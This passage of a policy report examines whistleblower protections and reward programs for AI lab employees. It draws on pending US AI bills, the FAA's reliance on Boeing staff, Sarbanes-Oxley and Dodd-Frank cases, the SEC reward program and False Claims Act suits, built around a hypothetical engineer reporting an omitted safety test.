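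In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. An amendment still has to be added to the Senate's bill and survive negotiations with the House. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate text was still the one its armed services committee had approved (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

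The Great American AI Act would protect much less. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection for employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. The draft would not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

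In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a serious defect, because state laws already protect people who report violations. He still considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors, and it would authorize the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write detailed rules. These duties would at least create violations for employees to report. Trahan's office has signalled it may strengthen the whistleblower section.

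For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock found no consensus on which laws that includes. If the draft overrode SB 53's transparency rules, employees could report breaches of the similar federal rules instead. But if a court decided that it also overrode SB 53's whistleblower chapter, Californians would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and the draft contains no replacement.

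In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's provisions but doesn't mention whistleblower protection. If Congress passes this bill first, it could create a federal recipient for companies' reports but put off employees' reports until a later year.

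### Reports received so far

Nobody can yet say how well the AI channels work. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual figures on employees' reports. The figures will cover only reports the office has reviewed, and the statute doesn't require the office to disclose how many led to any action.

The AI Office had published no figures for its tool by early 2026, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. The company also reports that the Commission received 20 whistleblower submissions in 2024 under its law on large digital platforms, and about 100 antitrust messages a year since 2017. If the AI tool attracts similar numbers, 36 staff could read every report, but checking what a frontier model can do would take them far longer.

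A low count of reports would be hard to interpret. In the first months of 2024, the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023. That increase was far larger than any plausible increase in danger at Boeing's factories. A panel had blown off a Boeing airliner in flight that January, and the news coverage and the FAA's appeals for information probably persuaded people to report problems they already knew about.

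### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checks on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. These employees were supposed to act for the government, but Boeing's managers supervised them and Boeing paid them.

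In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software for the 737 MAX activated by mistake, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". In its September 2020 final report on the aircraft, the House transportation committee found that four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

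The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even representatives without those fears might have said nothing about the simulator test, perhaps because they thought someone else had dealt with it. But an agency that relies on the reported party's employees for information gives that party control over much of its evidence.

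The committee found that FAA managers, who weren't on Boeing's payroll, had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, in disputes over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. This is weaker evidence of capture, because regulators can honestly disagree about engineering and the decisions don't show that Boeing had any power over the managers who made them.

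In December 2021, Senate commerce committee staff published accounts from seven whistleblowers who had worked at Boeing, the FAA and elsewhere in the industry. The whistleblowers described undue pressure on engineers and production staff, and said the FAA's oversight had eroded. Accounts from seven people who chose to speak to Congress can't establish how common the pressure was, but the 2016 survey suggests that many others had felt it.

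Congress had already changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each of Boeing's representatives individually, and the representatives can talk directly to FAA staff. It's illegal for a Boeing supervisor to interfere with their work, and the FAA can fine the supervisor personally.

An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, reducing the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still retaliate through the representatives' salaries and the ranking that decides who loses work first in a downturn. The panel also found that senior managers' beliefs about Boeing's safety culture differed from what other employees described.

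The pressure had also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of its 2024 revenue, for safety violations, most of them in the months around the January 2024 accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the representatives to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards.

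Two weeks later the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own aircraft, with Boeing and the agency's inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA has a practical reason to delegate, though the decision could be read as giving in. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and US passenger airlines went from early 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Alternating also lets the FAA compare the aircraft it inspects with those Boeing inspects.

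AI regulators will probably have to delegate too. Bullock warns that the auditors required by a new Illinois law will compete to cause AI companies as little trouble as possible, because the companies choose and pay them. The Great American AI Act has a stronger design, which would let CAISI set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke their licences. Boeing's experience suggests going further and having the regulator assign the auditor and collect the fee from the lab, so that the lab could not withhold a contract from an auditor who asked about the missing test.

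### When the government is also a customer

A government that buys AI has power over the labs that sell it, because it can cancel a contract or refuse to sign one until a lab fixes a problem. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that technology companies proposed safety measures to keep their federal contracts. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed a bill to formalise this power by having the defence secretary write reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

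A government agency can also depend on the lab. Suppose a defence agency has spent a year building the lab's model into its systems and expects the new version in two weeks. The official managing that project, like the research executive, would have to explain a delay. The lab can't dismiss the official, but it doesn't need to, because the official already wants the launch. A part of the agency with no stake in the project would be a better recipient.

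Federal contracts can also weaken the reporter's legal protection. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. So if the engineer's model were part of a classified project, a secrecy clause in the contract might override California's ban on silencing covered employees. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

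But selling to the government also gives a lab's employees some protection they may not know they have. A federal law covers employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can go to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the official who oversees the contract, among others. A court might require the danger to be connected to the contract, which would exclude many dangers in a lab's commercial products. Both houses of Congress have passed bills to strengthen this law, but FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that they still had to agree on one text. The House version leaves out contractors who work for the intelligence agencies.

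An agency that promotes an industry has a subtler conflict of interest than one that buys from it. The FAA once had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, but the problems with the 737 MAX came later. Removing that duty evidently wasn't enough while the agency still relied on Boeing's staff for information.

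The government bodies that receive AI reports have similar double roles. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) describes the AI Office as supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI while protecting people against its risks. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI its own legal basis and authorise $100 million a year in funding, but the secretary would still appoint its director.

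A government can also be too eager to act. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. This shows that the federal government can take a model off the market quickly. Bullock criticises the lack of due process and the improvised legal basis, and notes that many commentators questioned the administration's motives. An engineer who only wants one test put back into a review may hesitate to give the government a reason to shut down a lab it dislikes. That worry could silence the engineer as effectively as capture would, even though the reported party has no power over the outcome.

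### Choosing between agencies

A choice of agencies helps if they don't all have the same reason to ignore the report. Two federal agencies may well have the same reason because both answer to the president, though their officials may be careful and honest. If the White House wants the model released, telling both may increase the risk of exposure more than the chance of success, as it did when two recipients answered to the same executive.

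California's attorney general is a more independent second recipient, because voters elect that official and the president can't remove them. But the attorney general may forward the report. Staff on the state's whistleblower hotline have to refer calls to the appropriate authority, which for a question about a frontier model could be the federal agency the engineer was trying to avoid. An engineer who trusts the state more than the federal government should say so in the report, although nothing in SB 53 requires the attorney general to honor that preference.

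When a report can go to several recipients, it's also possible that none of them takes responsibility for it. The attorney general might see the missing test as a technical matter for CAISI, while CAISI, whose testing depends on voluntary agreements with the labs, might see it as a matter for law enforcement. Each could refer the report to the other in good faith until the two weeks ran out.

Legislators could let reporters choose the recipient and still make one agency responsible for each report. The first recipient would remain responsible until another confirmed in writing that it had taken over, and would need the reporter's consent before passing on their name. If the report concerned a pending launch, the recipient could have three working days to ask the lab to preserve the test logs. An official can make this request without deciding who is right, and a request that covers every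 test of that model needn't reveal what the reporter said.

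## Remedies and rewards: what statutory whistleblower programs have delivered

When an engineer reports a failed test, asking the lab to preserve its test logs doesn't protect the engineer's job. If the lab fires the engineer over the report, a retaliation law can make it pay for the harm. The engineer can win even if the test turns out to have had a bug, because the claim is about the firing. A reward program pays reporters a share of the money recovered because of their information. Reporters don't need to have been harmed, but they get nothing unless someone recovers money from the wrongdoer.

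Congress designed the main federal whistleblower remedies and rewards to catch fraud. These programs have run for decades, so unlike the AI laws, they have results to examine.

### A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, step by step

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The act protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. The protection covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

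Suppose the engineer's lab has listed its shares and told investors that its launch reviews include every serious test result. The engineer tells a manager that the missing test makes this false, and loses the job three weeks later. The case would then go through these steps:

1. The engineer files a complaint within 180 days with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation under more than twenty federal laws.
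2. OSHA checks whether the complaint describes a protected report, an employer who knew of it, a punishment and some reason to connect them. If not, it dismisses the case.
3. An investigator hears the lab's side. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the engineer, it can order the lab to give the job back at once, even if the lab objects.
4. Either side has 30 days to request a hearing before one of the department's judges, who considers the evidence afresh.
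5. The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, and then to a federal appeals court.
6. If the department has reached no final decision after 180 days, the engineer can take the case to a federal trial court and ask for a jury.

An engineer who wins gets the job back, lost pay with interest, legal costs and compensation for other losses. None of the people involved can put the test back into the launch review, although OSHA sends the SEC a copy of the complaint. The process also takes far longer than two weeks. In an audit of cases from 2007, GAO found that the review board alone took from 30 days to more than five years.

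### What Murray v. UBS changed

In a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the engineer has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the firing, even if the lab had other reasons. The lab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway.

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that trading desk leaders were pressing him to skew it. UBS fired him in February 2012 and said it was cutting jobs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't have to. An employer breaks the law even if it removes a whistleblower for a kind reason, such as thinking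 the person would be happier in a job without reporting duties.

This matters most when the stated reason for a firing is true. In the earlier example, the engineer had emailed two pages of a test log to a friend, and couldn't prove a pretext without the lab's records of how it had treated others who did the same. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley test, the lab needs those records to defend itself. If they show that the lab usually gives a warning for such an email, it will probably lose. California's SB 53 divides the burden of proof the same way, so lab employees already have this advantage when that law protects their reports.

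After the Supreme Court's ruling, the appeals court threw out the verdict in Murray's case again in February 2025, this time because of how the judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury. Murray faced a second trial thirteen years after losing his job.

### Why nobody knows how often reporters win

Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied more than 700 decisions the Labor Department issued in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), he reported that employees won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that reached a departmental judge. Many lost before anyone considered why they had been fired, for example because they had filed too late or worked for a subsidiary. Congress has since doubled the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days and made clear that the law covers subsidiaries.

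Most reporters who win anything do so through settlements, which Moberly's figures leave out, so those figures make reporters' chances look worse than they are. Safety News Alert gives the outcomes for all the retaliation laws OSHA enforced from 2005 to 2014. OSHA dismissed 58% of complaints and found merit in 2%. Employees withdrew 16% and took 1% to court. The remaining cases settled, 15% through OSHA and 7% in other ways. The success rate therefore depends heavily on whether settlements are counted as successes.

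| What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A finding of merit, among cases OSHA decided | 3% |
| A finding of merit or a settlement, among all cases | 24% |
| A finding of merit, a settlement or a withdrawal, among all cases | 40% |

The last row overstates how often employees succeed, because some withdraw when they run out of money or find another job, though others withdraw because the employer has paid them privately. In its audit, GAO found that 21% of cases closed in 2007 ended favourably for the employee, nearly all through settlements with the employer. It warned that the true share might be somewhat lower.

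The 3% in the first row is also misleading because employers facing strong complaints have good reason to settle early, which leaves OSHA to decide complaints that are weaker than average. But some employers will also pay a small sum to get rid of a weak complaint. Without knowing how much people received, an outsider can't tell whether a settlement made up for a lost career or barely covered legal fees.

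The uncertainty is large enough to change the engineer's decision. In the earlier example with a captured recipient, the engineer expected to gain 4 from reporting and lose 6 from retaliation, and so stayed silent. If the law gives a punished reporter a 24% chance of getting everything back, the expected loss falls to about 4.6, which still exceeds the gain. If the chance is 40%, the loss falls to 3.6 and the engineer reports. Both figures assume full compensation, but an AI researcher's biggest loss may be unvested shares, whose value is hard to agree on.

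Sarbanes-Oxley cases make up only a small share of the retaliation cases OSHA handles. OSHA reports completing 114 of them in the 2023 fiscal year, down from 163 in 2018, while its total across all retaliation laws rose by a quarter to 3,649. It is unclear from these counts whether companies retaliated less or reporters went elsewhere.

When OSHA does find merit in a complaint, it can order strong remedies. EHS Daily Advisor describes one order requiring ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees it had suspected of leaking information to the Wall Street Journal, and another requiring Wells Fargo to pay a whistleblower $22 million. The ExxonMobil order came in 2022, almost two years after the firings. The company had accused one of the two employees of mishandling proprietary information, which is close to what OpenAI said about the safety researchers it dismissed in October.

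OSHA may soon lose responsibility for these cases. JD Supra reports a proposal for the 2027 fiscal year that would leave the agency with only retaliation claims under the workplace safety law and 76 staff, about two-thirds of its current whistleblower team. A new office could build more expertise in fraud. But the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also send complaints to the Labor Department, so its sponsors have reason to care who will investigate them.

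### The SEC's reward program

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC must pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when they volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million. They can stay anonymous, even to the SEC, by filing through a lawyer, but they must identify themselves before receiving an award.

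The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. Most of these awards were for tips from earlier years, so dividing 48 by 27,000 doesn't give the odds of being paid.

The year before, the SEC had awarded $255 million, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Part of the fall may be chance, since one very large case can dominate a year's total. In 2023 a single person received $279 million. But the SEC also lost 17% of its staff in 2025 and changed its enforcement priorities. In *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, Sadoudi (2026) calculates that the share of claims the SEC granted fell from 34.5% to about 15.6%, a drop that the size of a few awards can't explain.

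The next quarter was worse, with the SEC rejecting all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). Payments recovered later in the fiscal year and were running slightly ahead of 2025 by August, but the average award had fallen to a record low (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

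Congress protected whistleblower awards from annual budget decisions by having the SEC pay them from a fund filled with penalties from wrongdoers. The fund held $318.5 million at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. But the SEC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, decide which cases to bring and whether a tip contributed to them. A reporter can ask a court to review the denial of an award, but can't make the agency open a case.

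### Digital Realty v. Somers: the price of telling only the company

Dodd-Frank also protects whistleblowers against retaliation, and more strongly than Sarbanes-Oxley does. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, lost his job after complaining about possible securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank protection didn't cover him, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. Somers had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

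| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Protects someone who told only the company | Yes | No |
| First step | Complaint to OSHA | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Time limit | 180 days | Usually six years |
| Lost pay | Paid once | Paid double |

If an employee on $300,000 a year is out of work for two years, the difference is $600,000. The employee can get the better protection by reporting to the SEC before the company retaliates, even on the same day as the internal report.

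The reward rules, however, encourage employees to report internally first. The SEC can increase an award if the employee used the company's own channel before going to the SEC. It also treats a report as received on the date the employee reported internally, as long as they go to the SEC within 120 days. But an employee who waits could be fired on day 30 with only the weaker protection. Legislators who want employees of AI companies to give their employers a chance to fix problems should give internal and external reports the same protection.

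### The False Claims Act: suing when the government won't

Under the SEC's program, a report leads to no action if the agency isn't interested. The False Claims Act, by contrast, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone knowingly cheats the federal government out of money. This is called a *qui tam* suit.

The reporter files the suit in secret, and only the government receives a copy. The government has at least 60 days to investigate, and courts often extend this period. If the government joins, it takes over the case and the reporter usually receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds. If it declines, the reporter can continue alone and receive 25% to 30%. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

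Reporters filed 1,297 of these suits in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record, set a year earlier, was 980. The department's *Fraud Statistics* separates results by whether the government pursued the case.

| | Government joined | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments, 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
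| Reporters' shares, 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |
| Settlements and judgments since October 1986 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Reporters' shares since October 1986 | $8.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

Much of the $2.29 billion in the 2025 row for declined cases may never be collected, although the row suggests that reporters now do almost as well alone as with the government's help. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, which was still on appeal. Without that verdict, declined cases come to about $0.7 billion, or 18% of the year's remaining total from private suits. Reporters are paid only from money collected, and their $44 million share is less than 2% of the $2.29 billion, which also suggests that much of it had not been collected.

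Cases the government declined to join have still brought in $7.9 billion over four decades, money it would probably not have pursued by itself. In 2022 they produced more than the cases it joined, mainly because of a $900 million settlement with the biotechnology company Biogen. A good case can therefore continue even if an official rejects it because of capture, overwork or bad judgment. None of the other channels considered so far gives a reporter this much power over what happens after a report is made.

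### How the government can still end the case

Brook Jackson lost the power to pursue her suit without the government when the government had it dismissed. Jackson worked for about two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, which ran three test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She told supervisors about breaches of the trial rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit". Her suit alleged that Pfizer had given the agency manipulated data. The government declined to join and at first let her proceed, but later sought dismissal, arguing that the case lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with requests for evidence.

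In *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November on the grounds that the claims had always belonged to the government. The government's reasons for seeking dismissal may well have been sound, but it had bought and authorised the vaccine, so it was also deciding whether a court should examine its own decisions. A defence agency that had built a lab's model into its systems would be in a similar position.

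Jackson's retaliation claim failed too. The trial court found that she hadn't adequately shown that her complaints counted as protected activity under the Act, or that Ventavia knew they did. A lab engineer's claim could fail in the same way if the engineer told a manager that a test was missing but didn't mention that the lab had billed the government for a tested model.

The government can weaken a whistleblower's suit without trying to stop it. According to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*, the government declined to join the Janssen case, the whistleblowers won at trial, and in August 2025 the Justice Department told the appeals court that the judge had made multiple legal errors.

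### The constitutional challenge

Some defendants argue that private suits on the government's behalf are unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed a doctor's claim that her employer had overcharged Medicare. The judge reasoned that anyone who enforces the law for the United States is a federal officer, whom the president must appoint.

On 1 September 2026 an appeals court reversed that ruling. In the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), the court explains that an officer holds a continuing position, while a whistleblower pursues one case, earns no salary and can't hand the job to a successor. The Justice Department defended the law, and four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

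Defendants also argue that private suits take executive power away from the president and leave him unable to ensure that the law is faithfully executed. The appeals court sent both arguments back to the Florida judge. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that constitutional challenges are also before two other appeals courts, and Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports that one of those cases has gone to a mediator. According to Cleary Gottlieb, two judges on the court that dismissed Jackson's appeal had already written in 2025 that the law raised serious constitutional questions.

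For now, private suits can continue everywhere in the country. But the constitutional challenge targets what makes them hard to capture, which is that they don't depend on the executive branch to enforce the law. Frier Levitt describes an argument made to one of the courts that Congress revived private suits in 1986 because it didn't trust the executive branch to enforce the law, and that this motive makes them unconstitutional. If the Supreme Court eventually accepts that argument, Congress couldn't safely give AI employees a similar right to sue. Laws that let employees sue over their own firing wouldn't face the same problem, because those employees are enforcing their own rights.

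### Do rewards bring out more fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the False Claims Act offers whistleblowers rewards because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

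That is a big difference, as one would expect if money matters. But health care differs from other industries in other ways. Doctors and nurses, for instance, have professional duties to patients and may object to misconduct more readily than bank employees would.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos dealt with this problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by studying only False Claims Act suits. They used appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain in some parts of the country but not others. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share ended in settlement. If money had mainly attracted bad cases, those shares should have fallen.

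*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Andrew Call and colleagues, 2018) compares federal enforcement actions over false financial statements that involved a whistleblower with those that didn't. When there was a whistleblower, penalties were roughly $90 million higher for the company and $50 million higher for its staff, convicted executives got about two more years in prison, and enforcement moved faster. Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, so they probably didn't cause the whole difference. Good inside evidence would still help an investigator prove what an executive knew, and the engineer's case also depends on proving that.

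Rewards don't seem to replace moral motives. At least 87% of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker had a moral motive, at least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how many people a reward would persuade. Beri and Baker acknowledge that payment might weaken moral motives and that experiments on this have had conflicting results, but conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

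### Whose tips get attention

Beri and Baker cite an estimate by Alexander Platt, a law professor, that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. At the 2025 volume, each person would have to sort between 540 and 900 tips a year, including those from the two prolific senders.

Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) used records obtained under freedom of information law to study who won awards. It found that the money went disproportionately to people with lawyers, especially clients of a small group of firms that file often, some staffed by former SEC officials.

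This could happen without favouritism, because the lawyers usually earn a share of the award and so reject weak cases, and a former official knows what an investigator needs to see. But private lawyers now do much of the SEC's triage, and they don't have to explain to anyone why they turned a case down. They also choose cases by the likely payout, so a tip about a huge danger that would bring only a small fine would be a poor investment for them, however good the evidence.

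### False reports and late reports

Critics worry that rewards encourage people to invent complaints. Two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips, which shows how much noise an open channel can attract. The agency can permanently bar someone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. This rule protects the award process but doesn't limit people who send tips without ever claiming an award.

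Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying a safety rule costs a lab 30, the fine for breaking it is 100, and a lab that breaks it has a 50% chance of being fined.

| Chance that an obedient lab is fined by mistake | Expected cost of obeying | Expected cost of breaking the rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
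| 5% | 35 | 50 | Obey |
| 25% | 55 | 50 | Break the rule |

Thousands of false tips take up an agency's staff time but hardly affect how companies behave, as long as the agency checks them properly. Companies lose their reason to comply if it believes too many of them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the stronger rewards in health care had led to more frivolous suits. That is somewhat reassuring, but they studied large frauds that became public, not every tip that wasted investigators' time.

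The worry about late reports is better founded, because the reward usually grows with the fraud. Suppose a reporter would get 20% of a penalty that stands at $50 million and rises by $10 million a month. Reporting now earns $10 million, and waiting a month earns $12 million. Waiting pays more on average unless the chance that somebody else reports first is at least one in six. The False Claims Act counters this by generally rewarding only the first person to file. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. It also reduced four awards because the reporter had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

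Delay would be much more dangerous at an AI lab, because a court can order a company to repay the money from an extra month of fraud but can't take back an attack plan that a released model has given to a criminal. A reward for AI reports therefore shouldn't grow with the harm. A better rule would pay the full amount only to someone who reports before the launch or within a few days of learning about the problem.

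### When there is no fine to share

When a whistleblower's reward is a percentage of the penalty, its size depends on the size of the penalty. The table applies the SEC's percentage range to penalties under two laws that cover AI labs, one in California and one in the EU, although neither jurisdiction pays rewards under these laws.

| Penalty | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 at the maximum of $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
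| An EU fine of 3% of turnover, for a lab with $20 billion a year | $60 million | $180 million |
| A danger that breaks no law | $0 | $0 |

The California award would cover less than a fifth of the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The SEC's rules wouldn't allow that award, because they require a penalty of more than $1 million. The European award would replace the lifetime earnings from almost any career.

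Existing programs could cover some AI safety concerns, though they weren't designed to. If a lab tells investors that it never hides a failed test, and an executive hides one, the statement may be securities fraud. Securities fraud rules apply to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. If a government contract requires particular safety tests and the lab bills for a model that didn't pass them, the False Claims Act may apply. In the engineer's case, the omission has so far misled only readers of an internal file, so neither program would pay.

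In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made employees waive their right to awards.

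Beri and Baker propose a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would receive tips, investigate them and pay for them. They suggest starting from the SEC's range of 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and paying a larger share if penalties are too low to compensate people for leaving well-paid AI jobs. They say the reward should always be smaller than the penalty, since otherwise an employee and a company could break a law together and split the difference. They might exclude auditors and others whose job is already to find violations. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Wu (2025), which is more theoretical.

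They also recommend anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, enough staff to read them, and advice for people who aren't sure that what they saw was a violation. They warn against starting with very large rewards, because companies could cite a generous program as a reason to reject audits. They would prefer to extend the program gradually to more laws. Export controls on AI chips would be a sensible place to begin. Smuggling chips is clearly illegal, there are goods to trace, and the government can impose large penalties, so the existing formula would work with few changes.

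It would not work for the missing test if leaving the test out broke no law. An office could pay a fixed sum for such reports from public funds, but somebody would then have to decide how dangerous the model was. Experts disagree about that, and a reporter who was paid more for a greater danger would have a reason to exaggerate it. Paying for facts that the office can check would avoid much of this. An investigator with access could find out in a day whether someone had deleted a failed test from the launch review, without having to judge what the result meant for the model's safety.

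The office could also insure reporters instead of rewarding them. It would replace a reporter's salary and lost equity while a retaliation case went through the courts, and recover the money from the lab if the reporter won. Murray would then have received payments during his thirteen-year wait for a second trial. Insurance gives people less reason than a reward does to invent a report, since it only restores what they had. An employee who expected to be fired anyway might still invent one to qualify, so the office would need to check that some evidence supported the concern before paying.

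If the engineer reports to the captured recipient, insurance would have to replace more than a third of the loss from retaliation to make reporting worthwhile. A reward would have to be worth more than 5 to the engineer, which is half the value the engineer places on getting the problem fixed, because the report has only a 40% chance of success.
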